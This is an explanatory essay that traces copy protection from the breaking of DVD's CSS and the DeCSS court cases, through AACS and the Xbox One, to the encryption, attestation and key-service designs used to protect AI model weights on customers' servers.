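David Wagner, who had found flaws in mobile phone encryption and testified against DVD CCA, also thought that no design could secure a software DVD player against dedicated individuals. Hoy quoted him in a reply declaration and took this as an admission that people could get at the secrets only by improper means. That may have been useful in court, but it does not address Wagner's technical point.

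Schneier allowed one exception, writing that "if you assume secure hardware, the scheme works", because an attacker cannot run a debugger inside a sealed device. The device would have to contain both the decryption and the screen, since otherwise the plaintext would come out on the cable between them. He said this was why the industry wanted to move decryption into the monitor. But he did not expect it to succeed, because he considered tamperproof hardware "largely a myth" that would be just one more barrier somebody eventually overcame.

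Two Norwegian experts, Stig Frode Mjølsnes and Håkon Styri, were more hopeful about hardware than Schneier. In a September 2000 report for the prosecutors, which the Oslo first instance court quotes, they thought that a tamperproof device for decrypting and displaying films would meet the requirements of CSS, while a software-only version met hardly any of them. Schneier also believed that sealed hardware would be enough, but he doubted that anyone could build it.

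His argument about software is hard to fault, and both Xing's key and the screen-capture programs support it. His claim about hardware is a prediction that the events of 1999 did not test. Neither group is known to have opened a hardware player to get its key. They had no reason to, since the same secrets were available in a program they could examine at home, and after 30 October they did not need a player's secrets. When CSS fell, it was still an open question how long a well-made chip would have kept a player key from the player's owner, and how much money and effort an attacker would have needed to extract it.

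## 2000 to 2004: Lawsuits over a secret already published

The film industry could not make CSS secret again, so it tried to stop people from passing the secret on. Between 4 and 23 November 1999, its lawyers sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers, demanding that they take down DeCSS or links to it. About 25 of the sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Johansen's site stopped offering the program around 8 November, but a link to it was back by about 11 December.

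DVD CCA sued on 27 December 1999, 82 days after the release of DeCSS. By then it had found at least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries, that had carried the program or linked to it. About 93 of them still did. The lawsuit made the problem worse, because angry programmers set out to spread the code as widely as they could before a judge ruled. Some handed out diskettes at the courthouse or printed parts of the code on T-shirts, and others held contests for new ways to distribute it.

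The studios brought a second case in New York, and Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen. All three cases concerned the same program but relied on different laws and had different outcomes.

### New York: a ban on distributing the program

In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, and two other people, who settled. The previous November, Corley had written an article about DeCSS for the magazine's website and posted the program with it.

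The studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which prohibits bypassing the technical protection on a copyrighted work and offering the public a tool designed mainly for that purpose. The studios accused Corley only of offering the tool, so they did not have to prove that anyone had copied a film with it.

The film studios won *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently barred Corley from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

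Corley's lawyers had argued that the DMCA did not cover CSS. The law protects a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work, and they said that a cipher with 40-bit keys was too weak to qualify. Kaplan replied that the statute defines the phrase by what a measure does in ordinary use. Playing a CSS disc normally requires licensed keys, so CSS controls access however easily it can be broken. A law that covered only unbreakable measures would protect only the owners who did not need it. This was the most valuable part of the ruling for the studios, because the law still protected CSS after the cipher had been broken.

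Corley also invoked the right to free speech. Kaplan accepted that programmers express ideas in code, but held that the government may still regulate what the code does when it runs. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the decision and compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. The judges called restricting some communication and tolerating some decryption "two unattractive alternatives", and wrote that the choice between them belonged to Congress.

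The most important practical objection to a ban was that it would achieve nothing, because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Corley's side compared an injunction to locking the barn door after the horse had gone. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he reasoned that accepting the argument would give anyone who expected to be sued a reason to get other people to break the law too. He also held that the spread of DeCSS elsewhere did not excuse Corley from adding to it, since his site had many visitors and someone new might get DeCSS each day the site offered it.

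That is a good reason to stop Corley, but stopping him did not stop DeCSS from spreading. After a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending trial) in January 2000, Corley took the program down, urged readers to post their own copies, and kept a list of links that had grown to nearly 500 by July. The final order barred the links as well. It did not bind the other sites, and Kaplan recognised that some of the foreign ones were arguably beyond the reach of American law. When the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the order fifteen months later, it mentioned in passing that DeCSS was still widely available.

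Kaplan compared the release of DeCSS to a newspaper printing the combination to a bank vault. The bank would have to reset the lock even if no reader ever used the combination. But resetting a lock would cost a bank far less than replacing CSS would have cost the studios.

### California: when a trade secret stops being one

DVD CCA's own lawsuit relied on trade-secret law. California defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, was a part-time Linux user who had learned of DeCSS from a news site for programmers and put it on a web page. DVD CCA argued that Johansen had obtained the secret improperly, because Xing's licence did not allow customers to reverse engineer its player, and that Bunner knew or should have known this.

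On 21 January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing DeCSS but did not bar them from linking to it. The judge thought CSS was still legally a secret, because otherwise anyone who stole a trade secret could end its legal protection by posting it online quickly and widely.

The case then moved between courts for four years. The Court of Appeal overturned the order on free-speech grounds. In August 2003 the Supreme Court of California disagreed, holding in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) that a court may stop someone from publishing a trade secret that the person knows was improperly obtained. But it assumed, without deciding, that CSS was still a secret. Stanford CIS (2003), an internet law centre, noted that the judges called their decision "quite limited" and sent the open question back to the lower court. In a brief for Bunner, the digital-rights group EFF (2003)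 put "preliminary" in quotation marks, since the order was by then nearly four years old.

DVD CCA tried to drop the case before the Court of Appeal ruled. The court decided it anyway, because the issue was likely to come up again, and ruled for Bunner in February 2004.

The Court of Appeal's reasoning depended on two dates. The first was the day Bunner posted DeCSS, because he had not disclosed a secret if the information was already generally known by then. DVD CCA could not say when he posted it. The state supreme court had written that Bunner ignored a demand to remove the program, but the Court of Appeal found that none of the 66 letters on the lawyers' list had gone to him. The second date was the day of the injunction. Even if Bunner had done wrong, an order against disclosure could prevent further harm only if there was still a secret to disclose. The judges wrote that by the time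 DVD CCA sued, hundreds of sites had posted the program and the people most interested in having it could already get it.

A trade secret has legal protection only while it is secret, so its owner can lose that protection through somebody else's wrongdoing. Copyright, by contrast, protects a film against copying no matter how many people have seen it.

Publication does not always end a trade secret. The California Court of Appeal acknowledged that a secret might survive a posting so obscure or brief that competitors never notice it. The person who took the secret may also still have to pay damages after it becomes public. Neither point helped DVD CCA, because the program had been copied very widely and DVD CCA had asked for an injunction and no damages. It argued that Bunner should be liable for repeating what he knew to be stolen, even if many others knew it too. But most people who hear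 of a famous leak also hear that it was a leak, so under that rule much of the public could break the law by telling a friend the secret.

The judges disliked what this meant for owners of secrets. They quoted a warning from an earlier case that any internet user can destroy valuable intellectual property by posting it, a passage Kaplan had also quoted in New York. But Kaplan could apply a statute that prohibited distributing DeCSS no matter how many people already had it. Trade-secret law had developed around business rivals, who want to keep a stolen secret to themselves as much as its owner does. The court observed that the defendants in this case instead "wanted the whole world to have it".

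DVD CCA's case was also weak because California does not treat reverse engineering as improper in itself. The claim therefore depended on the licence that Xing's customers clicked to accept, and the judges found only thin evidence that anyone had agreed to it. They stressed that they were not making a final ruling on whether CSS was still a trade secret. The judges also cited an online discussion from July 1999 as proof that people had already reverse engineered CSS. That is doubtful, because neither group that broke CSS had working decryption code, by its own account, until about two months later. The spread of DeCSS in November and December is enough to support the ruling without that discussion.

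Bunner seems to have removed the program soon after the lawsuit began, so the injunction kept his copy offline, along with those of any other defendants who obeyed it. The program remained easy to find elsewhere.

### Norway: the buyer's right to watch the film

Norwegian police searched Johansen's home in 2000, and prosecutors later charged him under a section of the criminal code that punishes breaking through a protection to get unauthorised access to data. He faced up to two years in prison.

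The Oslo court acquitted Johansen in January 2003. It held that someone who buys a DVD, as he had, is entitled to watch the film on it, even on a player the studios have not approved, so his access was not unauthorised. The charge of helping others get unauthorised access also failed, because DeCSS had lawful uses and the prosecutors had not proved criminal intent. An appeal court acquitted him again in December 2003, and the prosecutors dropped the case in January 2004.

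Corley's lawyers had made much the same argument in New York, saying that a person who buys a DVD has the copyright owner's permission to view it and may therefore decrypt it to watch it on Linux. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed, saying that permission to view a film does not include permission to decrypt it. Norway had no equivalent of the DMCA at the time, so its judges had to decide whose data it was, and they decided in the buyer's favour.

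The prosecution cannot have done much to limit the availability of DeCSS. The first verdict came more than three years after the program's release, and even a conviction would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

### Whether broken protection still deterred people

The law controlled companies much better than it controlled the public. By 2000 two of the CSS licensees were planning players for Linux. A manufacturer that wanted to ignore the rules could by then have found the keys and the algorithm free on the internet, but it would have risked a DMCA lawsuit.

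This was still true in 2009, when a federal court in California stopped RealNetworks, the parent company of Xing, from selling RealDVD, a program that saved copies of DVDs to a hard disk. RealNetworks had a CSS licence, and the court found that it had probably violated both the licence and the DMCA. The studios knew whom to sue, and RealNetworks had a business to lose. A customer that had signed a contract with an AI company would be in the same position.

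The evidence from the New York trial is mixed on whether the public used DeCSS to share films online. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that any particular person had decrypted a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet. But their investigator had downloaded five to ten films that came from DVDs, and advertisements for decrypted films had first appeared in large numbers in late 1999.

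Copying a film was also hard work. The studios' expert needed between 20 and 45 minutes to decrypt *Sleepless in Seattle* with DeCSS. The expert could compress the result to about 650 megabytes, small enough for a one-dollar recordable CD. Matching the sound to the pictures afterwards took another 10 to 20 hours. To send the compressed film over a home modem at its full rated speed of 56,000 bits per second would have taken

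650,000,000 × 8 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 93,000 seconds ≈ 26 hours

Slow connections and tedious software probably deterred more people from copying DVDs in 2000 than CSS did, but both obstacles were temporary. Kaplan expected the harm from copying to grow as homes got faster connections.

The two sides' experts disagreed about how much CSS itself did to prevent copying, and the appeal judges could not resolve the question from the evidence. They found only that something in either CSS or the safeguards its licence required made it difficult to copy and compress a film without a tool like DeCSS.

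The DVD format did very well, although DVD CCA had in its complaint called the piracy that DeCSS made possible "fatal to the DVD video format". By the time of the New York trial, little more than three years after DVDs went on sale, they brought in about 35 percent of Warner Brothers' worldwide home-video revenue. Home video made up about 40 percent of the company's income from distributing films, which suggests that DVDs accounted for around 14 percent of that income. DVD sales kept growing until the middle of the decade.

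So the studios could make a great deal of money from discs whose protection had failed. It is less clear that CSS and the law helped them do so. Many households were replacing their video cassettes and would have bought DVDs anyway, and nobody can observe how many more discs the studios would have sold if CSS had held.

Meanwhile, software that could read CSS discs without a licence became common. The VideoLAN project's free library, libdvdcss, lets programs such as the popular VLC media player open them. It does not depend on Xing's key or any other single key that the studios could revoke. Its developers released version 1.6.0 on 29 July 2026, almost 27 years after DeCSS.

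Several major versions of Linux, including Debian and Fedora, still leave out libdvdcss because their makers worry about copyright law. Some provide a tool that lets users install it themselves.

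## After 2005: What later copy-protection systems changed

If CSS fell because its designers made avoidable mistakes, a system without those mistakes should have lasted longer. Such a system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), was built for Blu-ray and HD DVD, the two high-definition formats that followed DVD. A consortium of film, electronics and computer companies, including Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, Intel and Microsoft, developed it, and their joint company, AACS LA, issues the licences and keys.

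Unlike the designers of CSS, AACS LA published its specification, in April 2005. The latest revision, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), includes a published cipher and the ability to revoke individual devices' keys among its aims. The cipher is AES, a US government standard since 2001, with 128-bit keys. Trying every key, as Demsky did with the 40-bit keys of CSS, is infeasible at that length.

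Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, reviewed the AACS design a week later in Princeton CITP's *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*. He sometimes used CSS in class as an example of how not to use cryptography, but thought AACS "very competently designed". He expected it to control who could make players but not to stop people from sharing films online, because somebody would still extract the keys from a licensed player.

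### How to revoke one player among eight

In CSS, thousands of players shared each key. AACS has room for 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, different sets of keys, enough to give every player its own. But CSS had put a separately encrypted copy of the disc key on the disc for each player key. With 16-byte keys and 2.1 billion sets, such a list would take up

2³¹ × 16 bytes ≈ 34 gigabytes

and a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds only 25. Many players also have no internet connection, so the keys they leave the factory with must open every future disc, whichever other players AACS LA has revoked by then.

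*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, by Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2001), described the solution that AACS uses. For example, a tree groups eight players into pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), the pairs into halves (1–4 and 5–8), and the halves into the whole set. Every player, pair and half has a key, and so does the whole set. Anyone with a group's key can compute the keys of all the smaller groups and single players in it, but nobody can use those keys to compute the group's key.

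Each player receives the keys of the groups next to its own, and never the key of a group it belongs to:

| Player | Keys it stores | How it gets key 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3–4, 5–8 | computes it from 3–4 |
| 2 | 1, 3–4, 5–8 | computes it from 3–4 |
| 3 | 4, 1–2, 5–8 | cannot get it |
| 4 | 3, 1–2, 5–8 | already has it |
| 5 | 6, 7–8, 1–4 | computes it from 1–4 |
| 6 | 5, 7–8, 1–4 | computes it from 1–4 |
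| 7 | 8, 5–6, 1–4 | computes it from 1–4 |
| 8 | 7, 5–6, 1–4 | computes it from 1–4 |

So each player can get every player's individual key except its own. To revoke player 3, AACS LA encrypts the media key (the equivalent of the disc key in CSS) with player 3's individual key and puts that single entry on new discs. The other seven players can decrypt the entry, but player 3 cannot.

Revoking players 3 and 4 also takes one entry, encrypted with the key for the pair 3–4. Revoking players 3 and 6 takes two, because the only group that contains both is the whole set. To make this possible, each half and each pair has an additional tree of separate keys that only its members receive. One entry then reaches everyone in 1–4 except player 3, and the other reaches everyone in 5–8 except player 6.

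With these extra trees, each of the eight players stores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 keys. In a tree with h levels below the top, each player stores h(h + 1)/2 keys. A reader's comment under Princeton CITP's *AACS* gives 22 levels for the real system, which makes 253 keys per player, or about four kilobytes. On the disc, the scheme needs an average of 1.28 entries per revoked player, according to AACS LA, so a thousand revoked players would take up about 20 kilobytes.

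The specification also allows several devices to share one set of keys, and all copies of a given version of a software player shared a set. Revoking those keys affected everyone using that version, as it had with Xing.

### The leaks from December 2006

HD DVD films went on sale in April 2006 and Blu-ray films in June. In late December a programmer using the name muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypted HD DVDs for anyone who supplied the right title keys. Muslix64 had obtained title keys from a software player. The motive was again a customer's annoyance, this time that software players reduced the picture quality or refused to play the film unless the monitor and video card had an approved copy-protected connection, which few had at the time.

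In Princeton CITP's *AACS Decryption Code Released*, Felten and Alex Halderman called the decryption program unimportant in itself but expected it to be the first step in the "meltdown" of AACS. By mid-January 2007, other people were publishing title keys for more films.

A title key opens only one film, but in February attackers got two kinds of key that open many. On 11 February someone called arnezami found a processing key, an intermediate key that a player computes from its device keys to open an entry on the disc. *More AACS Cracking* (Schneier on Security, 2007) reported that it gave access to every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. On 24 February attackers published device keys from WinDVD, a software player. Princeton CITP explained that these keys open any disc the player can play.

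The processing key did so much damage because all the discs then on sale used the same set of processing keys. AACS LA could have avoided this. In a 2005 comment on Felten's review, a reader calling themselves Cypherpunk warned that attackers could publish a key that many players can compute, which would not reveal whose player they had opened. A reply suggested dividing the tree differently for different discs, which would have used a little more space on each disc but prevented any single processing key from opening them all.

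AACS LA could not revoke WinDVD immediately without stopping law-abiding customers from playing new films, as Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out. AACS LA announced new versions of the affected programs early in April, and on 16 April it announced that it had revoked the old keys. The first discs to exclude the old keys were due in shops on 22 May, 87 days after the WinDVD keys became public. Most of the delay is explained by the licence, which gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys.

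Some customers got the new discs a few days early and confirmed that the leaked keys no longer opened them. But on 17 May, five days before the official release, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program, AnyDVD, to open the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA revoked all the others.

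AACS LA could find out which player SlySoft had used. One reader suggested pressing a test disc that only half of all key sets can open, trying it in SlySoft's program, and then repeating the test within whichever half contained the key. With two billion sets, this takes only 31 rounds. But AACS LA would then have to wait another 90 days before it could act.

Somebody also publicly posted a processing key for the May discs on 23 May, and AACS LA did not revoke it until 7 September, 107 days later. A further update in April 2008 lasted about five days, and attackers broke the next one, in August, on the day it appeared. The public did not get a key for the September 2008 discs until March 2009, though commercial programs may have opened them earlier. AACS LA was still issuing updates in 2022.

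Blu-ray had a second layer of protection, BD+, whose specification was confidential. One analyst expected it to last ten years. SlySoft broke it in November 2007, just over four months after its announcement.

### What revocation achieved

None of these attacks broke AES, and none of the leaked keys let attackers compute the keys of all other players, whereas a single CSS player key had. Revocation also worked as its designers had promised, and each revoked key stopped working on new discs. The DVD industry could not have done this after October 1999. Another reader of Princeton CITP wrote that AACS at least prevented "a copying utility which never needs updating". DVDs have had such a utility, libdvdcss, for decades, while the makers of Blu-ray copying programs had to keep finding new keys.

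How much this helped the studios depended on timing. Suppose attackers need A days to find a key for newly updated discs, and AACS LA then needs R days to get the next update into shops. New films are protected for A days out of every A + R. If R is 90 and A is 5, as in April 2008, the share is

5 ÷ (5 + 90) ≈ 5%

It would be two thirds if attackers needed 180 days, and zero if they had a key in reserve, as SlySoft did. AACS LA might have shortened the notice period, but Princeton CITP estimated that making and shipping the discs alone would take at least several weeks.

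Even a short delay could be valuable, because a film earns much of its money in the first weeks after release. But the next key to leak decrypted the films that the delay had protected, along with everything released before them. Changing keys over time can prevent a key stolen today from decrypting yesterday's messages. A disc player cannot fully use this technique, because its owner expects it to play both old and new films.

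Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) noted that, as with CSS, nobody could revoke a key without knowing it had leaked. The designers of AACS partly addressed this with traitor tracing. A studio can put several versions of a few short scenes on a disc, each encrypted differently, so that a player can decrypt only one version of each scene. The combination in a pirated copy then helps identify the player. With two versions of each of ten scenes, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Tracing can show AACS LA which keys to revoke next, but by then the film is already on the internet unprotected.

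The industry also turned to the law, as it had in 1999. AACS LA sent takedown notices to websites that carried the February 2007 processing key, but users of the news site Digg reposted it so persistently that the site's managers gave up removing it.

### The Xbox One

AACS fixed CSS's weak cipher, short keys and sharing of keys among large groups of players, but it still allowed software players. Schneier had written in 1999 that a scheme like CSS would work if the hardware were secure, but he doubted anyone could build such hardware. Games consoles are a good test of his view because their makers can do without software players.

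Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. Tony Chen, who had worked on Xbox security since 2011 (Microsoft, *Tony Chen*), described its protection in public talks in 2019. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports that the designers treated the console's owner as the attacker. Console makers often sell consoles for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than aiming for perfect security.

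The designers trusted only the main chip, which Microsoft had developed with AMD. The chip's parts were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable cost. Chen (2019) explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the designers did not trust data from the hard drive, the flash storage or even the working memory. The chip therefore decrypted a game internally and re-encrypted it with a different key before placing it in memory. A software player on a PC could not do this, and the PC's owner could look through the memory.

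The most important key inside the chip was available only at the very beginning of start-up, and no program could reach it after that. The console checked each stage of its software before running it. Microsoft could also permanently change fuses in the chip to stop an owner from going back to an older software version with a known flaw.

The designers had also planned for breaks. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, Microsoft could replace every layer of the software except the start-up code in the chip, which nobody can change after manufacture. The keys also changed between versions, so someone who broke one version could not use that break to decrypt later updates and games.

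Chen said that nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating in almost six years. 3mdeb's report of the talk is less clear, and mentions a group that bought several consoles, stripped the chip layer by layer and broke the protection. Both accounts can be true if the group never released anything that other people could use. Chen's team had accepted in advance that an attacker with a semiconductor laboratory would get past almost any protection.

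In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on the Xbox One's start-up code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls it the first compromise at that level in about twelve years. The attack lets the owner run any software and, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), decrypt the games and the console's own software. Microsoft cannot fix the affected consoles with an update.

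The break applies to the original 2013 model. Microsoft had improved later hardware, and *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists protection against this type of physical attack among the features of the 2017 Xbox One X. By March 2026 the Xbox One's successor had been on sale for more than five years, so the protection had held for most of the time it mattered commercially.

Microsoft controlled much more of its system than DVD CCA did. DVD CCA depended on hundreds of licensees to hide its keys, and an attacker only had to get them from the most careless one. For the Xbox One, Microsoft specified the chip, wrote the operating system, decided which programs could run and sent out the updates. It also didn't have to let other companies make PC software that played its games, and attackers had found the keys to both CSS and AACS in PC player software.

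The console may also have had fewer determined attackers. Microsoft offered a developer mode in which owners could run their own programs, and lecture slides from the University of Waterloo suggest such concessions as a way to delay hacking. The Linux programmers who helped to break CSS had no comparable option. Having fewer attackers probably explains only some of the twelve years. Gaasedelen also had to build new instruments for his work, which Semiconductor Engineering describes as far beyond the scope of most development teams.

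### Time to a break and damage after it

A copy-protection system can be good at delaying the first break, at limiting the damage afterwards, or at both. The three systems differ widely:

| | First sale to first public break | What the maker could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CSS | early 1997 to October 1999, about two and a half years | almost nothing, once one key revealed the rest |
| AACS | April to December 2006, about eight months | revoke leaked keys on new discs, again and again |
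| Xbox One | November 2013 to March 2026, over twelve years | strengthen new consoles, but not repair the 2013 model |

AACS had a far stronger cipher than CSS but was broken in about a quarter of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because few people seem to have been attacking CSS in its first two years, while hackers were waiting for AACS. Still, this record gives little reason to think that a stronger cipher would have delayed the first break of CSS by much. The time depended mainly on how hard it was to extract a key from the weakest licensed player, which in both cases was a program on a PC.

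After the break, the strong cipher and the key tree kept one leak from exposing all the other keys and let AACS LA shut out a compromised player. CSS's owners could therefore have avoided the worst of what happened in the autumn of 1999, when they lost the ability to revoke anything, though they probably could not have prevented the loss of the first key.

Keeping the keys and the decrypted data inside a purpose-built chip, under one company's control, made later systems take longer to break. The Xbox One supports both Schneier's view that secure hardware makes a real difference and his expectation that somebody eventually breaks it. The 2026 attack must be carried out on each console separately, so it is not very practical for a pirate who wants to sell modified consoles, but someone who only wants to copy the data needs to break into just one.

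## 2025 and 2026: How encrypted model weights reach customers' hardware

The main change from CSS is that the hardware can arrive without the key. DVD players, Blu-ray players and the Xbox One all left the factory with keys inside. For a server that will run an AI model for a bank, the model owner can keep the key and send it over a network only after receiving proof of what hardware and software the server is running. This requires a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed place for the model to run, and attestation, which is a way to prove remotely that the environment is genuine.

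### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary computer, the operating system's core (the kernel) can read every program's memory, and whoever administers the computer controls the kernel. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the memory and blocks even the kernel from accessing it. The processor also turns off breakpoints, traces and other debugging features inside the TEE. This prevents the machine's owner from following a program as it runs, the method Schneier expected attackers to use on DVD software.

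Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that these protections have to be in hardware, because anyone who controls the kernel could disable a software-only protection. Intel and AMD build them into server processors. A TEE can contain one small program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, a list of rules from its design guide for these deployments, calls for a virtual machine. A virtual machine is convenient, but it puts an operating system and its possible flaws inside the TEE.

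Large models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the weights need protection on the GPU too. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE and can receive the weights encrypted and decrypt them internally. With other GPUs, the hardware can allow only the main processor's TEE to use the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not "airtight", because the weights travel from the processor to the GPU unencrypted. Even a GPU with its own TEE holds the decrypted weights in its memory, which matters if an attacker has physical access to that memory.

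A large model also has to be spread over many GPUs. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

So the model needs at least 13 GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's June 2025 design left out the security of those connections. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 protects 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as a single unit. It also says its protected systems run at up to 98% of the speed of unprotected ones. Real workloads may slow down more, but the slowdown is still far smaller than with homomorphic encryption.

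### Attestation

The model owner is not on site to check the hardware, and a customer could write a program that imitates a TEE. The hardware therefore has to identify itself and its software in a way that the customer cannot fake.

As the machine starts, it computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of software before running it. The standard method SHA-384, for example, turns a file of any size into 384 bits, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash. The hardware then signs the hashes with its attestation key, a secret inside the chip, and the signed statement is called the attestation. Only someone who has the attestation key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

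An attestation proves that a genuine chip is running exactly the software with those hashes, but not that the software is any good. Imran Siddique, an executive at the confidential computing company OPAQUE, makes this point in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A program with a function for exporting the weights will pass attestation if the model owner has approved it.

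The method also fails if the attestation key leaks. Whoever has the key can sign a statement that their own program is an approved TEE. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that nobody can tell from the signature that the key was stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the service provider to guarantee that this key stays secret. When the customer runs the machines, the service provider is the party the model owner is worried about, so the guarantee has to come from the chip.

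The attestation key is the closest equivalent in these systems to a CSS player key, because it is a secret inside a machine that the adversary has. But it does not decrypt anything. A thief who extracts it must still send the model owner a false attestation to get the key to the weights.

### One deployment, from encryption to the first answer

Suppose a bank wants to run a private model on its own servers. The following steps combine the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with NVIDIA's.

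The model owner generates a data key and encrypts the weights with it. It then encrypts the data key with another key, the key-encryption key, which stays in a key service, a system that stores keys and decides who may use them. The bank receives two files and can decrypt neither:

encrypted weights = E(data key, weights)

encrypted data key = E(key-encryption key, data key)

CSS had a similar chain of keys, but every player contained the first key, the player key, while the key-encryption key never goes to the bank. Factories also pressed the same encrypted film onto every copy of a disc, whereas a model owner can use different keys for each customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key.

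They add that weights can be large enough to exceed a cipher's safe limits. AES-GCM, a common way of using the AES cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as one message, so the owner would have to divide a one-terabyte model into at least 15 pieces. This requires only careful engineering, whereas the designers of CSS had to keep the encryption light enough for a home computer.

At the bank, the server starts a TEE containing a loader, the program that will fetch the key, decrypt the model and run it. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the loader contains no secrets, because anyone could find them by taking the program apart. That happened to Xing, which had to put its player key in its player software because the software had no other way to get it.

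The loader contains no secrets, so both sides can read its source code. The model owner wants to be sure that the loader cannot save the weights to a disk, and the bank wants to be sure that it cannot send out the bank's questions. Both also need to know that the compiled program matches the source code. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the program separately and gets the same file, bit for bit. CSS licensees, by contrast, wrote their own players, and nobody inspected them before they went on sale.

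The loader now asks for the key. The key service replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Inside the TEE, the loader generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key decrypts it. The hardware then signs the hashes, the nonce and the temporary public key together:

attestation = Sign(attestation key; hashes, nonce, temporary public key)

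The nonce prevents the bank from reusing an old attestation, such as one made before somebody altered the server. NVIDIA requires fresh evidence from both the processor and the GPU, covering the firmware, start-up settings and software.

The closest counterpart in CSS is the exchange between a computer's DVD drive and the player program, in which the drive could not distinguish one program from another. An attestation identifies the program, and the temporary key ensures that only that program can read the reply.

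The key service compares the attestation with the model owner's policy, which lists the software and hardware the owner has approved. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the service must withhold the key. CSS had no such check when somebody played a disc, and the studios had to rely on the manufacturers' contracts.

The policy also lets the model owner revoke access more effectively than CSS did. Revoking a CSS player key did not affect discs already sold, but a model owner can refuse to release the key for a file that has been on the bank's disks for a year. The owner does have to keep the policy up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which a customer starts an old version of the loader that has a known flaw, uses it to get the key, and then exploits the flaw to take the weights. The model owner can prevent this by removing the old version's hash from the policy.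 Microsoft used fuses in the Xbox One's chip to prevent the same kind of attack.

If the attestation passes, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it to the bank. Only the loader has the matching private key. If the bank ran its own program and passed on an attestation from a genuine TEE elsewhere, it could not decrypt the reply. CSS had no comparable step, since its players never had to request a key.

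Inside the TEE, the loader uses the data key to decrypt the weights, moves them to the GPUs and starts answering questions. The bank is then in much the same position as the owner of a DVD player. A machine in its building holds both the decrypted weights and the data key, and only the hardware keeps the bank from reading them.

NVIDIA also requires a log of every attestation and key release, which must not include the weights, keys or questions. The owner might notice from the log that a server was requesting the key unusually often, but the log would show nothing unusual if an attacker copied the weights out of a TEE that had received the key properly. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to start.

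### Who controls the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. All of them require the model owner to trust the makers of the TEE hardware, but otherwise they differ a good deal:

| Where the key service runs | Whom else the model owner must trust | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In the model owner's account with the cloud company that runs the model | The cloud company, and everyone who can change the account's rules | A single changed rule can release the key |
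| On a machine belonging to the model owner | Its own staff and engineers | The owner must build a secure service and connect it to an outside network |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The people who write and check the key service's code | Some TEEs have no permanent storage for keys |

A cloud company's key service is the easiest to use, since it may already be able to check attestations from that company's machines. But the same company, or somebody who takes over the model owner's account, can get around the check. In one of the paper's examples, a thief gets into the account of an administrator at the model owner. Without attacking a TEE, the thief finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the policy so that the key service will decrypt for the thief.

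A model owner that runs its own key service avoids this, but has to write software that checks attestations, which is easy to get wrong. If the service accepts a signature without checking it properly, an attacker can replace the loader with another program. In a bank deployment, the advantage is that the service is outside the building and under the model owner's control. If the bank switches off the connection, it doesn't get the key.

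If the key service runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves the protected hardware. An attacker then has no account to take over and no key to intercept in transit, so the weights are as safe as the TEE itself.

RAND effectively requires this last option for models that need its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at those levels, where it is available, and sets these conditions:

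- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated confidentially and stored within the TEE.
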